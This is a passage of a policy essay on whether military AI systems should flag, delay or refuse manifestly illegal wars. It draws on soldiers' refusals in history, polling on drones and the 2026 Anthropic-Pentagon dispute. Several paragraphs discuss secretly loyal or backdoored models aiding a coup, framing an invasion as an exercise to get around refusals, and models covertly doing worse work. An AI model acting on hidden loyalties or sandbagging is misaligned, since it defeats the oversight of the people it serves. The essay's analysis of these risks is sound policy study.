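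Germany has a similar channel for its soldiers. Its parliament appoints a commissioner for the armed forces, and any soldier may write to them without going through superiors. Soldiers who take their complaints to the public have less protection. A court document published by BAILII, a legal database, describes a German officer who wrote in a journal that the generals should have refused government orders that broke international law. He blamed their failure to do so on "opportunism, cowardice, unscrupulousness", and in 2006 his supervising officer fined him 750 euros for disparaging his superiors.

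A determined government can defeat a confidential notice by cutting the communication line, appointing a friendly inspector or forbidding the legislators who receive it to tell their colleagues. Forethought's other proposals would make this harder by letting national security whistleblowers talk to Congress and by giving the Government Accountability Office, which audits the government for Congress, more capacity to examine military AI. None of this helps if the legislature supports the war, as the Russian upper house did unanimously in 2022.

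### A second key or a waiting period

A system can also stop until someone else approves the order. Forethought lists authorization by several people among the possible rules for autonomous weapons, mainly as a way to stop leaders from using the weapons against domestic opponents. For a flagged war, the second approval should come from someone the head of government cannot dismiss, such as a senior judge or the leader of the opposition.

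If there is only one keyholder, an enemy can paralyze a defender by killing that person. A safer arrangement has five keyholders in different cities and needs approval from any two. If each is reachable 90% of the time, independently of the others, at least two are reachable about 99.95% of the time. The system would also need an exception for forces repelling an attack on their own territory, but an aggressor could abuse that exception by staging a border incident. He could also threaten the keyholders or wait until he has appointed enough of them.

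Another AI could also hold the second key. Tom Davidson, who co-wrote Forethought's report on coups, suggests in the AXRP podcast interview *Tom Davidson on AI-enabled Coups* that one company's AI could control a military robot while another company's AI had the power to shut it down. This would protect well against a supplier that has built a secret loyalty into its model, but less well against an illegal war, because both companies sell to the same government and both models would learn about the war from much the same public record.

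A system can hold a flagged order for a set period, such as 72 hours, and then carry it out without anyone else's approval. A mistaken flag then delays the order but doesn't block it. But a country under attack can lose a great deal in 72 hours, and an aggressor who has planned for months can give the order three days early. The delay is useful only if someone with the power to cancel the order learns of it in time.

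### Refusing only offensive work

A system could keep shooting down missiles and evacuating the wounded while refusing to bomb another country or plan an advance into it. Its designers would have to classify every task in advance as offensive or defensive. Forethought mentions geofencing, in which software disables a weapon outside a permitted area. The operator would learn of a refusal immediately and could then give the task to people.

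Major Florian Pfaff, a career officer in the German army, refused in this limited way. According to The Week's *A soldier's right to disobey*, he was working on software to connect the armed forces' computer networks. Germany had stayed out of the invasion of Iraq in 2003 but let American and British forces use its airspace and bases. Pfaff thought the invasion was illegal and feared that his software might support it.

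Before refusing any orders, Pfaff took his doubts to a military chaplain, an army doctor, the parliamentary commissioner and his own superior, according to Hebeler's *Der Widerstreit von Gehorsamspflicht und Gewissensfreiheit des Soldaten*, a German commentary on the case. The superior would not discuss whether the war was legal and could not rule out that the software would support it. *Von der Pflicht zum Frieden* (Narr, 2006) recounts that Pfaff twice refused orders in April 2003. A military court demoted him to captain. He appealed, and so did the armed forces' attorney, who wanted him expelled.

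On June 21, 2005, the Federal Administrative Court acquitted Pfaff. DW's *Court Backs Soldier's Anti-Iraq War Stance* (2005) quotes a court statement that the constitutional right to freedom of conscience "cannot be superseded by an order". Pfaff got his rank back, and JURIST's *German court accepts soldier’s anti-Iraq war defense to not following orders* (2005) notes that he had the right to object even though he had never applied for conscientious objector status. Hebeler calls this the first ruling to find an order not binding on a soldier because it conflicted with his conscience.

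The judges asked whether Pfaff's decision was serious, deep and binding on him, but did not require it to be correct. They expressed "grave concerns" about the legality of the invasion and of Germany's help, but did not declare the war illegal. They also listed seven grounds on which a German soldier may or must refuse an order. One is that the order serves to prepare a war of aggression, but the judges did not decide whether that ground applied.

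Commentators criticized this part of the judgment for opposite reasons. Hebeler thinks the judges should have left out their long discussion of the war, because only the soldier's conscience mattered. Schultz, in *Was the War on Iraq Illegal?*, thinks they should have given soldiers a rule about illegal wars instead of leaving each one to make a moral judgment alone. A machine has no conscience for a court to examine, so its designers need the kind of rule that Schultz wanted. They can still copy Pfaff's approach, which was to raise the problem early, ask for assurances and refuse one project while remaining in the army.

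The German government's response shows how officials can weaken a right to refuse without abolishing it. The defense ministry gave its legal advisers internal guidance on soldiers who refuse orders for reasons of conscience. *Ein Ministerium windet sich*, published by the German civil liberties group Humanistische Union, reports that the ministry wanted to minimize the effect on readiness and argued that no competent international body had made a binding finding against the war. A Bundestag paper describes the guidance as widely criticized and as nearly reversing the judgment. A government could make the same argument against a flag. If it persuaded the designers to make the system wait for a binding finding, a single Security Council veto could prevent the flag.

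Pfaff's software also shows why offensive and defensive work are hard to separate, since a computer network serves both. Air defenses can protect an invading column as well as a city, and machines that do all the work at home free people to fight abroad. A lawful defender may also need to cross the border. The coalition that freed Kuwait in 1991 sent troops into Iraq to do it, which a strict geofence would have prevented.

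### Refusing everything

At the top of the scale, the system stops all work on the war, and nobody can override that decision. Current models can at least recognize blatant illegality in a written request. Hernandez Delgado describes an experiment by Mavi, Găitan and Coronado (2025), who gave eight language models 322 prompts that asked for help in breaking the laws of war, such as advice on targeting civilians. Most of the models refused more than 90% of the prompts, and the best refused over 98%. But the prompts tested conduct in war, not the decision to start one, and Hernandez Delgado warns that such refusals may fail in long exchanges or under deliberate attempts to get around them. A model may also help fully with an invasion if the operator describes it as an exercise.

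If the system refuses a task, it should do so openly. The blogger thezvi, in *Open Problems With Claude's Constitution*, quotes Anthropic's rule that a model which declines a task should act as a "transparent conscientious objector" and never secretly do worse work. A commander who is told that drones will not fly can plan around it, but no commander could rely on drones that might miss on purpose, even in a lawful war.

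Stopping all work can be disastrous for a defender whose war the system has wrongly flagged. Within a country, a system that stops whenever authority is in doubt could help whichever side has machines that keep operating. Davidson argues that plotters would need only about 10% of an automated army to be secretly loyal to them if the other 90% did nothing in a constitutional crisis.

Davidson wants military AI to follow the law, but he accepts several drawbacks that his interviewer, Daniel Filan, raises, including that the law is sometimes unclear. Filan says, half joking, that he is only 90% sure the US Air Force is constitutional, because the Constitution mentions an army and a navy but no air force. He also points out that breaking the law has sometimes turned out well, as when the American colonies left Britain. Davidson replies that once a government has automated its army, the designers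 will already have determined, perhaps without meaning to, whom the army supports if a state such as California declares independence.

He suggests that the software could predict how Supreme Court judges would decide the question if they were acting in good faith. The good-faith condition is meant to keep the software from helping judges who had joined a coup. Predicting their decisions would help little with wars, because American courts have refused to rule on them.

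A government can get around full refusal by using human crews, older software or another supplier. How long this takes depends on how many trained people it has kept.

### An invasion without a vote

Suppose a country's constitution requires the legislature to approve any invasion. On Monday the president, without asking for a vote, orders the army's planning software to schedule the invasion of a peaceful neighbor for Friday. The software finds no recorded vote, no attack by the neighbor and no other plausible legal ground. The UN has not condemned the invasion because it hasn't happened yet, so a system that had to wait for a UN vote would not act before Friday.

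| | A system that only notifies | A system that refuses |
|---|---|---|
| Monday | Prepares the schedule, warns the planners and sends a notice to eight legislators | Tells the planners why it will not prepare a schedule |
| Tuesday | The legislators demand an explanation, and the president says it is an exercise | Officers start to plan by hand, and the president orders the supplier to remove the block |
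| Wednesday and Thursday | The legislature can forbid the invasion or cut off the money for it, if enough members are willing | The planning falls behind, and the legislature may still know nothing |
| Friday | The invasion begins on time unless the legislature has stopped it | No invasion yet, but one may follow weeks later with human planners |

Notifying legislators works only if they act on the notice, while refusing the order delays the attack even if they do nothing, though people outside the army may not know about the delay. A mistaken refusal could do much more harm than a mistaken notice. If the president was really answering a secret request for help from a neighbor whose government was about to fall to an invader, the notice would lead to a tense meeting, but the neighbor might lose its independence because of the refusal.

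A better design than either would send the notice on Monday, continue planning, and require a second keyholder's approval before the first unit crossed the border. A president acting alone would then have to persuade a keyholder, but could explain a good reason in an hour. This would not stop a president whose legislature and keyholders all wanted the war.

### If the system does not flag a war

A flagging system might make some illegal wars easier to justify to the public. Under the combined rule, it would probably have left the 2003 invasion of Iraq unflagged, and the government could then have cited the lack of a flag as evidence that the war was legal. The law professor Shany (2026), in *In Claude We Trust?*, warns that people can shift responsibility for military decisions onto AI. He is writing about the choice of targets, but leaders could do the same with the decision to go to war.

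Designers can reduce this danger by never having the system call a war lawful. The screen would show "no finding", and the published description would list illegal wars the system would be expected to miss. The absence of a flag would still be slight evidence that a war is lawful. Suppose half of all wars are illegal, and the system flags 40% of the illegal ones and none of the lawful ones. Among unflagged wars, 37.5% would then be illegal, compared with 50% of all wars. Leaders would exaggerate that difference, much as they already do with a favorable legal memo. A conduct-only system has an advantage because nobody can cite its approval of a war if everyone knows it never assesses whether wars are lawful.

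### If the government orders a version without the flag

A government that plans a war years ahead will not want software that might report or obstruct the war. It can ask for a version that does not flag wars, and companies already make special versions of their models. *Claude's Constitution* (2026) covers Anthropic's general models and says that some of the company's specialized models do not fully fit it. Davidson thinks it might be completely legal under current American law to program military robots to follow only the head of state's instructions. The Pentagon has reportedly asked suppliers for models that refuse less.

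Shany argues that safeguards inside a system protect people better than promises in a contract, partly because outsiders struggle to monitor what states do in the name of national security. That is true while the safeguards are in place, but a customer with other suppliers available can switch to one with different safeguards.

The flag would be more useful against leaders who did not plan ahead. A president who inherits systems that flag wars and decides on a war in March cannot easily replace them by April, and trying to would alert engineers, contractors and probably some legislators. If a statute required the flag, ordering a version without it would itself be illegal, which would give those people a specific violation to report.

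A milder response may also stop more illegal wars, because governments have less reason to remove it. As an invented example, suppose full refusal would stop 60% of illegal wars by governments that kept it, but only 10% of governments would keep it. Suppose also that notifying the legislature would stop 15%, and 70% of governments would keep it. If governments that kept either response were as likely to start illegal wars as those that removed it, refusal would stop 6% of all illegal wars and notification would stop 10.5%. In practice, the governments most likely to start illegal wars would probably be the first to remove either response.

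Forethought thinks American legislators have a realistic opportunity to write such requirements into law, because Congress has to pass a defense bill every year and members can add provisions to it. It also concedes that some of its rules may slow the adoption of AI, and that protecting democracy matters only if the democracy survives foreign competition. Keeping a record and giving notice would slow an army very little, so they are the easiest parts of the scale to defend against that objection.

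## How far human refusal has restrained wars

The objection to conduct-only systems assumes that the prospect of soldiers refusing to fight restrains aggressors. If soldiers almost never refuse to fight in unjust wars, machines that never refuse would remove very little restraint. McMahan, who would like more soldiers to refuse, concedes that those who reject a particular war on moral grounds are comparatively rare in modern democracies. Armies often move them quietly to noncombat jobs, so nobody has a complete count.

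Refusal helps defenders only if it is more common among the aggressor's soldiers, so the reasons for refusing matter as well as the number who refuse. An invading convoy that turns back out of fear leaves a town just as safe as one that turns back out of conscience, but fear also makes defenders run away. The aggressor's soldiers may refuse more often even without moral objections, since most people will risk more for their own homes than for somebody else's.

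### Russian guardsmen in Ukraine

Some of the best-documented recent refusals happened in the first week of Russia's invasion of Ukraine. Mediazona's *We drove aimlessly through fields for days* (2022) draws on interviews with servicemen and on the lawsuits they brought after losing their jobs. Many belonged to the National Guard, a domestic security force that was supposed to follow the army and guard streets and public buildings in captured cities. Guardsmen say they arrived near Kharkiv before the army, mostly in canvas-covered trucks. Ukrainian artillery hit them on the first day.

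After four days in Ukraine, about 500 men in a Russian National Guard unit from Kabardino-Balkaria, in the North Caucasus, went home. Only a few dozen stayed. The unit's chief of staff had warned that anyone who crossed back into Russia would count as a war criminal. A general assured the men who left that nobody considered them deserters, but the Guard then dismissed them all for gross misconduct, citing "a lack of willpower and moral strength". About 140 sued, and by mid-2022 Russian courts had rejected every appeal. A ruling against 115 of them that May appears to have been the first official confirmation that anyone had refused to fight in Ukraine, according to The Moscow Times' *Russia Confirms Sacking 100 Servicemen for Refusing to Fight in Ukraine* (2022).

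The men who sued did not call the war wrong. They insisted that they had never refused to fight and had only asked for proper support, because nobody had trained them to storm a city. One offered to go back if his unit got standard armored vehicles. By contrast, 12 members of a riot squad from Krasnodar decided that the order to enter Ukraine was illegal. The Guard dismissed them too, and nine had dropped out of their joint lawsuit by the first hearing.

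What people told a Russian court in 2022 is poor evidence of what they thought. Parliament had just made it a crime to discredit the armed forces, so a man who wanted his job back had good reason to complain about trucks and not mention the war. The timing of the guardsmen's departure is better evidence. The men, from Kabardino-Balkaria, entered Ukraine with the invasion on February 24 and left after the shelling. The war had been illegal from the first morning, but by the fifth day they knew how dangerous it was, which suggests they left because of the danger.

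Russia invaded with at least 150,000 troops, so these 500 men were about 0.3% of the force. Servicemen in at least 17 cities asked human rights groups for help, so the real total was higher, but even 3,000 refusals would have been 2%. In the earlier invented example, replacing soldiers with drones made almost no difference when only 2% of the soldiers would have refused.

In September 2022 the Russian government also adapted by calling up 300,000 reservists, stopping contract soldiers from leaving when their contracts ended, and making refusal to fight punishable by up to three years in prison. Soldiers' refusals may have weakened the attack on Kharkiv, but they did not stop the war.

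### Russia in 1917, Vietnam and Lebanon

Refusal had far greater effects in Russia in 1917. In March, soldiers of the Petrograd garrison, which had well over 100,000 men, stopped shooting at demonstrators and joined them, and the tsar abdicated within days. The new government kept fighting Germany and Austria-Hungary. When it launched an offensive in July, some regiments met to discuss their orders and refused to attack. Estimates of how many soldiers deserted that year range from a few hundred thousand to well over a million.

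These men had lived through almost three years of war, and close to two million Russian soldiers had died. Many of them were peasants who wanted to be at home when their villages divided up the landlords' estates. Some also objected to fighting for territory, but exhaustion is the simplest explanation for a collapse on that scale. The collapse plainly benefited the invader, though historians still argue about who was to blame for the war in 1914. When the German army resumed its advance in February 1918, hardly anyone opposed it, and Russia had to sign away Ukraine, Poland and the Baltic provinces.

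American soldiers in Vietnam also refused more as the war went on. The Army counted about 15 desertions per 1,000 soldiers in 1966 and more than 70 in 1971. Most deserters left from bases outside Vietnam, and many of them gave family or money troubles as the reason. In Vietnam itself, some units refused to go on patrol or deliberately avoided the enemy, and soldiers attacked their own officers and sergeants with grenades hundreds of times. The United States had begun to withdraw in 1969, before refusal was at its worst, so refusal did not start the withdrawal, but it gave commanders another reason to hurry.

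The bombing that took place after the infantry left Vietnam is more relevant to military AI. In December 1972, when fewer than 30,000 American troops remained in South Vietnam, B-52 bombers attacked Hanoi and Haiphong for 11 days. One pilot, Captain Michael Heck, refused to fly, and the raids went on without him. A bombing campaign needs a few thousand willing people, while a ground war needs hundreds of thousands. Because machines had already replaced much of the labor of war, refusal mattered less.

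Israel's invasion of Lebanon in June 1982 led to the clearest case of refusal on principle, because soldiers began refusing while Israel was winning. About 3,000 reservists signed a petition asking not to serve in Lebanon, and roughly 170 went to prison for refusing. Colonel Eli Geva asked to give up command of his armored brigade rather than lead it into West Beirut, and the army dismissed him. In 1985, after about 650 of its soldiers had died and huge crowds had protested at home, Israel pulled back to a strip of southern Lebanon, which it held until 2000. The reservists probably added to the pressure to withdraw, since they voted and told people at home what they had seen, but nobody can separate their effect from that of the deaths and the demonstrations.

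### Invasions that almost nobody refused

In the summer of 1938, General Ludwig Beck, chief of the German army's general staff, tried to persuade the other senior generals to resign together if Hitler insisted on attacking Czechoslovakia. They would not, and he resigned alone. A year later, about 1.5 million German soldiers invaded Poland with very few open refusals. Most of the Germans who refused military service for reasons of conscience were Jehovah's Witnesses, and the regime executed more than 250 of them. They rejected every war, so their refusal is not evidence that soldiers were judging this war in particular.

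Iraq's war over Kuwait shows that soldiers' willingness to fight depended much less on the cause than on the danger. In August 1990 Iraqi troops took Kuwait in about two days, with no known mass refusal. By the end of February 1991, after more than five weeks of bombing, tens of thousands of Iraqi soldiers had deserted, and the coalition had taken more than 80,000 prisoners. The comparison is imperfect because many of these men were conscripts in the trenches, not the elite troops who had led the invasion. But the occupation was just as illegal in the autumn, when most of them stayed at their posts.

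These cases cannot show how often leaders decided against a war because they doubted their armies would fight, since such decisions leave no refusals to count and perhaps no record at all. McMahan's prediction also concerns soldiers who believe that fighting in an unjust war is wrong and who have a legal right to refuse. Hardly any army has met both conditions, so history does not refute his prediction. It does suggest that obedient machines would remove a possible future restraint on aggressors more than a reliable existing one.

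### Why most soldiers obey

Nohle relies on psychological research to argue that a right to refuse would not lead soldiers to refuse in large numbers. The best-known experiment on obedience is Stanley Milgram's, at Yale in the early 1960s. An experimenter told volunteers to give a man in another room a stronger electric shock each time he answered a question wrongly. The man was an actor and the shocks were fake. No law obliged the volunteers to continue, but 26 of the 40 continued to the strongest shock.

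Milgram then varied the setting. When the volunteer sat in the same room as the victim, 40% continued to the highest shock. When two other supposed volunteers, also actors, refused partway through, only 10% did. Critics have since argued that many volunteers suspected the shocks were fake, and results from a laboratory may not apply to an army. But the influence of others' refusal fits what happened near Kharkiv, where nearly a whole unit left together.

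After the Second World War, the American sociologists Edward Shils and Morris Janowitz, who had studied German prisoners, concluded that loyalty to a small group of comrades, more than belief in Nazism, had kept most of them fighting. Some historians give ideology a larger part, especially on the eastern front. If comrades matter as much as Shils and Janowitz thought, individual refusal will usually be rare, but refusal can spread very fast once the group gives up. An aggressor therefore cannot be sure that an army that seems perfectly obedient will stay that way, a worry he would not have with machines.

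### Soldiers at the parliament in Seoul

Refusal has been more effective when a government sent soldiers against its own people. On December 3, 2024, President Yoon Suk Yeol of South Korea declared martial law and sent troops to seize the National Assembly, which the opposition controlled. Citizens and legislators blocked their way. Prosecutors later said that Yoon had ordered the soldiers to break in and to open fire if necessary. *Obedience to Civilian Authority Is Dangerous Too* (Parsons, 2025) describes special forces soldiers who retreated instead, some bowing in apology.

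Parsons, a philosopher, argues that these orders were not patently illegal. A South Korean president may declare martial law in certain circumstances, and the soldiers could not know that night that Yoon had failed to meet the requirements, so they had a legal case for obeying. Parsons still thinks they had a duty to refuse, because the president was using the army to eliminate his political opponents. He accepts that a wider duty to refuse carries risks, so he limits it to passive refusal by soldiers who will accept punishment.

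Because the soldiers hesitated, the legislators had time to vote. Less than three hours after the declaration, the 190 members who had reached the chamber voted unanimously to end martial law, and Yoon agreed to lift it before dawn. When the Constitutional Court removed him from office in April 2025, it attributed the vote partly to the soldiers' passive conduct.

Soldiers are less likely to refuse orders in an invasion than in a coup, and their refusal is less useful. The soldiers in Seoul stood face to face with people who spoke their language, much like the volunteers who had to sit beside Milgram's victim. They also only had to hold back for a few hours, because the legislature inside the building had the power to cancel the order. A pilot ordered to bomb a foreign barracks can't see the people inside, and none of them can call off the war if the pilot hesitates. The Petrograd garrison,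 like the soldiers in Seoul, faced its own people in the capital, and it brought down the tsar by refusing to shoot them. The Korean case is therefore good evidence that obedient machines would make coups easier, but weak evidence that they would make wars of aggression easier.

### Does safety for soldiers make war more popular?

Voters may restrain leaders even if soldiers do not. In a *New York Times* and CBS poll from September 2014, 71% of Americans favored air strikes against the Islamic State in Iraq, but only 39% favored sending ground troops. The gap may mean that people support a war more readily when it puts fewer of their own soldiers at risk, but "ground troops" may also have suggested a longer and more ambitious war, so the poll cannot isolate the effect of risk.

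In *Drones and Support for the Use of Force*, Walsh and Schulzke (2018) used experiments to try to measure how support for an attack depends on the type of force used. Participants read a mock news story about al-Qaeda camps in Yemen. They were randomly assigned a version that described a planned attack by drones, crewed aircraft or paratroopers, and then rated the attack from 1 (definitely do not carry it out) to 7 (definitely carry it out). One sample of 1,000 people was representative of US adults. A second sample of 1,202 came from an online marketplace where people do small tasks for pay.

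In the representative group, the odds of fully supporting the attack were 28% lower if it used paratroopers rather than drones, after allowing for age, party and similar traits. If 40% of readers would have fully supported the drone strike, about 32% would have fully supported sending paratroopers. Support for drones and for crewed aircraft did not clearly differ. Readers expected many more American casualties from a ground attack, but about the same chance of success and of civilian deaths from all three options, so concern for the troops probably explains the lower support for paratroopers.

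Walsh and Schulzke call the effect modest. It could be decisive when opinion is closely divided, but leaders often don't need it. Walsh and Schulzke point out that more than 70% of Americans supported the 2003 invasion of Iraq, which used a large ground army.

Walsh later doubted even the modest effect. People who learn that the government chose drones may infer that the mission is especially dangerous for ground troops, so McDonald and Walsh (2020), in *The Costs of Conflict and Support for the Use of Force*, told participants that the weather had determined the choice of weapon. In three experiments, support for using drones no longer differed from support for using ground troops.

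*Comparative Public Attitudes about Drone Strikes* (Alparone, Kantorowicz and Klein, 2025) repeated the Yemen scenario in 2022 surveys in Italy, Poland and Germany. Across the three countries, support averaged 3.77 out of 7 for using paratroopers and 4.00 for using drones. The difference is about a tenth of the usual spread in people's answers, and in Germany it was not statistically significant. Telling respondents that drones put none of their country's personnel at risk made no clear difference.

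| Experiment | Participants | Drones compared with ground troops |
|---|---|---|
| Walsh and Schulzke, representative group | 1,000 Americans | Odds of full support 28% lower for ground troops |
| Walsh and Schulzke, online workers | 1,202 Americans | Odds of full support about 35% lower for ground troops |
| McDonald and Walsh, weather decides the weapon | Three experiments | No difference |
| Alparone and colleagues | 5,485 Italians, Poles and Germans, across all versions of the story | Support 0.23 points higher for drones on a 7-point scale |

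When Alparone and colleagues told readers that drone strikes had often killed civilians, support fell by more than one point, over four times as much as using drones had raised it. An earlier experiment by Walsh, described in Lawfare, compared a raid expected to cause about 25 American casualties with drone strikes that would probably fail or would kill civilians. The civilian deaths may have reduced support the most. Irregular Warfare Initiative's *What Makes a Weapon Too Horrific to Use?* found that harm to civilians was the strongest reason people opposed a strike.

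These results suggest that conduct-only systems would increase support for war more by sparing civilians than by keeping soldiers safe, which is the effect critics worry about. The public might also become harder to satisfy. In another of Walsh and Schulzke's experiments, people led to expect few civilian deaths felt more regret than people who expected many, although the number of deaths was the same.

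### What the surveys leave out

The Yemen story is about a single attack on terrorists, and none of these experiments asked people to support the conquest of a peaceful neighbor. They also measured opinion before the fighting, but casualties mostly reduce support as a war goes on. The political scientist John Mueller, whose work Walsh and Schulzke discuss, found that support for the wars in Korea and Vietnam dropped sharply with the first losses and more slowly later. Other researchers find a weaker link between casualties and support. For example, support for the American mission in Somalia was already falling before the 1993 battle that killed 18 soldiers.

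Leaders may also fear casualties more than voters do. Walsh and Schulzke cite several studies in which officials believed the public would not tolerate losses, regardless of what polls showed. NATO fought over Kosovo in 1999 without ground troops, partly for this reason. Machines could therefore remove a restraint that comes mainly from leaders' own beliefs, and public surveys would not detect the change.

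Newer studies of autonomous weapons do not settle whether they make war more popular. Zwald, Kennedy and Ozer (2025), in *The political viability of AI on the battlefield*, found that Americans blamed a drone's operator less for civilian deaths when the machine had more autonomy. If the blame does not shift to anyone else, mistakes will do leaders less political harm. Peace Research Center Prague's *Does the public support the usage of autonomous weapons?* reports an experiment in the United States, Brazil, Germany and China. Information about the risk of hitting the wrong target changed support for the weapons in similar ways in all four countries. Whether the enemy was a terrorist group or an aggressive state made no significant difference. Most people would want to stop either enemy, so the experiment doesn't show how the public would react if its own country were the aggressor.

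### Finding enough people to fight

A government needs recruits even if every soldier obeys and no voter complains. An army that loses 1,000 people a week must find 52,000 a year to stay the same size. In 2022 Russia waited seven months after invading Ukraine to order a call-up, presumably because its leaders knew how unpopular it would be. Hundreds of thousands of people left the country when it came. The Wagner group, a private military company, recruited tens of thousands of men from prisons. By July 2024 the city of Moscow was offering recruits 1.9 million rubles, then about $22,000, to sign up.

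The difficulty of recruiting soldiers restrained Russia more visibly than refusal did. It affected when the government expanded its army, whom it sent and how much it paid them, though it did not stop the war either. If machines replaced soldiers, an aggressor would be limited by money, factories and parts instead. It would still have to pay for every drone it lost, but it would not have to recruit prisoners or explain soldiers' deaths to their families.

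### The wars that machines would make easier

Obedient machines would remove very little restraint on a quick, successful invasion. Iraq took Kuwait and Russia took Crimea with soldiers who obeyed orders, and neither government had to recruit a new army first. In such wars, soldiers have rarely exercised the restraint that McMahan fears losing.

Losing human refusal as a restraint would matter much more in a long war or an occupation. Over time soldiers desert, recruits become expensive and voters object to the deaths, but a leader with enough machines could keep fighting despite all this. Schwartz, Chin and Bartos argue that drones are already making conflicts longer and harder to resolve. Defenders would benefit too, as Russia would have in February 1918. The government that cared least about its own people's exhaustion would have the advantage, and that government is more likely to be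 an aggressor than a democracy.

Replacing soldiers with machines would remove the pressure to stop that builds up after years of failing in a war, and no test of legality can reproduce it. A flag for manifestly illegal wars would take effect at the start of a war, when soldiers hardly ever refuse, so it would add a restraint that human armies have mostly lacked. The closest substitute for the lost pressure may be a rule that authorization for a war expires after a few months, so that the government has to ask the legislature to renew it while the war is going badly.

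## Whether political institutions do judge the cause

In the United States, the War Powers Resolution already requires a president to get approval from Congress to continue a war past 60 days. In 2026 the United States attacked Iran without congressional approval, and it still did not have that approval when its operations continued past the limit.

A conduct-only system leaves political institutions to judge the cause of a war, which makes sense only if they examine it. The United States in 2026 is a direct test, because its armed forces used Claude, Anthropic's language model, in two operations of doubtful legality while the company and the government were arguing about which uses a supplier may forbid.

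### The dispute over "any lawful use"

In July 2025 the Pentagon signed contracts worth up to $200 million each with Anthropic, Google, OpenAI and xAI. The Intercept's *AI Giants Work Hand-in-Hand With the Pentagon, Contracts Reveal* (2026) draws on more than 400 pages of contract documents that the outlet obtained through a lawsuit. The companies agreed to build prototypes for uses ranging from logistics to "warfighting". They would also advise the Pentagon on its AI strategy and could receive briefings on its missions in return.

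The argument with Anthropic began two months later. Anthropic said in court that the Pentagon insisted in September 2025 that Claude be available for "all lawful uses", according to The Vanguard USA's *Anthropic seeks D.C. Circuit rehearing on supply chain label*. In January 2026 a Pentagon strategy memo made this general policy by requiring "any lawful use" terms in AI contracts. Anthropic says it gave up all its restrictions except those on mass surveillance of Americans and fully autonomous weapons.

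Dario Amodei, Anthropic's chief executive, explained both limits in a statement that Stratechery's *Anthropic and Alignment* reproduces. He argued that some mass surveillance is legal only because the law has not caught up with AI. For example, the government can buy detailed records of Americans' movements and web browsing without a warrant. He objected to fully autonomous weapons mainly because he thought current models were too unreliable.

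Neither limit concerned the legality of a war. The Pentagon could have respected both and still used Claude to plan an invasion that broke the UN Charter, as long as people made the final decisions to fire. Amodei accepted that the military makes operational decisions, and NDTV Profit's *Anthropic Seeks Court Rehearing In Fight Against Pentagon Blacklisting* quotes him as saying that his exceptions concerned "high-level usage areas". Anthropic therefore left the decision for war to the government, as the builder of a conduct-only system would, and the two did not disagree about it.

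On February 27, President Trump and Defense Secretary Hegseth announced on social media that they would remove Anthropic from the federal supply chain. OpenAI signed a contract for classified networks the same day. The United States and Israel attacked Iran the next morning. On March 3 Hegseth formally declared Anthropic a supply chain risk, a label normally reserved for companies with ties to foreign adversaries. The Pentagon then gave its offices 180 days to remove the company's products and barred contractors from using them in Pentagon work.

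### The court rulings

Hegseth relied on two procurement laws, and Anthropic challenged them in separate courts. National Law Review's *D.C. Circuit Upholds the Anthropic Ban* explains why the results differ. One law applies only when an adversary might sabotage or subvert a product. On August 27, Judge Rita Lin in San Francisco held that this law did not cover a company that openly enforced the terms of its contract. She also found that the government had punished Anthropic for its public criticism.

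The other law covers "any person" who might sabotage or "otherwise manipulate" a product. On September 25 the federal appeals court in Washington upheld Hegseth's use of it by two votes to one. Judge Gregory Katsas reasoned that Anthropic manipulates Claude's design when it trains the model to refuse certain tasks. The majority saw no reason to doubt the company's good intentions, but held that the law depends "on what Anthropic does, not why Anthropic does it" (ETV Bharat, *US Federal Court Says Pentagon Can Label Anthropic A Supply Chain Risk*, 2026). Judge Karen LeCraft Henderson dissented. She did not think the law covered "a contractor's honest and upfront enforcement of restrictions" (Formosa Deportiva, *Federal appeals court upholds Pentagon designation of Anthropic as supply chain risk*).

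Anthropic asked for a rehearing on October 13. The government opposed the request on November 18, arguing that the case raises no legal question of broad importance (Foretek, 2026, *Feds Urge DC Circ. To Deny Anthropic Risk Suit Rehearing Bid*). Two days later, Morse predicted that the full court would probably take the case, because it had reversed similar rulings for the executive in three major cases since 2018 (Morse, 2026, *The D.C. Circuit Curbed Pro-executive Panels Before. Is Anthropic's Case Next?*). The exclusion remained in force while the request was pending.

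If the ruling stands, it will affect more than surveillance and autonomous weapons. A company that trains a targeting model to refuse unlawful strikes also changes what the model will do, and the majority did not think the reason for the change mattered. The Pentagon could therefore treat a conduct-only system as a supply chain risk if it refused a strike that officials considered lawful. Katsas was concerned about tasks that the Pentagon considers "contractually authorized and necessary", so a refusal would be safer if the contract provided for it, and safer still if Congress required it.

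### What Claude did in Venezuela and Iran

On January 3, American forces seized Venezuela's president, Nicolás Maduro, in Caracas and flew him to the United States to face drug charges. According to a Semafor report quoted by Stratechery, officials monitoring the raid had Claude on their screens, with access through Palantir, a company that sells data software to the military. The report does not establish whether Claude helped plan the raid or only summarized incoming information.

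After the raid, an Anthropic official discussed it with a Palantir executive. The executive got the impression that Anthropic disapproved and reported this to the Pentagon. Anthropic denied having objected. Even if the executive was right, the conversation took place after the raid and was not an attempt to stop it. But Pentagon officials apparently took even the possibility of an objection seriously.

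More is known about Iran. The Intercept cites a *Wall Street Journal* report from March that US Central Command, which directs American forces in the Middle East, used Claude in the bombing despite Hegseth's ban. The uses included "target identification", which could mean anything from sorting old satellite photographs to proposing the buildings that aircraft then bombed. The public record does not show which.

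Bloomberg later asked Amodei whether the military had used his company's tools in the strike on the school in Minab. He said he did not know. The company could see from the news that a war had begun, but if his answer was true, it could not tell whether Claude was helping to break the rules of conduct, which depend on facts about each strike.

By November the Pentagon had stopped using Claude for "war activities", according to Emil Michael, its under secretary for research. In a television interview quoted in Freedom Bunker's *“Definitely” A Supply Chain Risk* (2026), he complained that Anthropic's terms ruled out battlefield management and weapons development. Those restrictions go well beyond the two limits Anthropic says it insisted on. He may have meant its earlier or general terms, but even his longer list doesn't mention whether a war is legal.

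### The government's reasons for using force

The Trump administration's legal argument for the raid on Venezuela was about the president's powers. VanLandingham writes that officials admitted the operation was a war, while the Justice Department insisted that it was not "war in a constitutional sense" and so did not need Congress's approval. Administrations of both parties have used this argument. D'Alessandra (2026) describes the test behind it in *Operation Epic Fury and the International Law on the Use of Force*. The Justice Department's Office of Legal Counsel, which interprets the law for the executive branch, allows a president to use force without Congress's approval if it serves the national interest and falls short of war in the constitutional sense.

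This test does not address the UN Charter. Officials presented the raid as the arrest of a man whom an American grand jury had indicted, but an indictment does not justify force as self-defense, and the Security Council had not authorized the raid. The United States also did not recognize Maduro as Venezuela's legitimate president, which might support an argument against his immunity from trial but does not permit a foreign army to enter the country. D'Alessandra lists Venezuela with Iran among the recent campaigns in which the administration has ignored or contested the rules on resorting to force.

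The raid lasted only hours, so a flagging system might still have missed it unless its designers had counted the removal of a country's president as serious enough to make up for the small scale.

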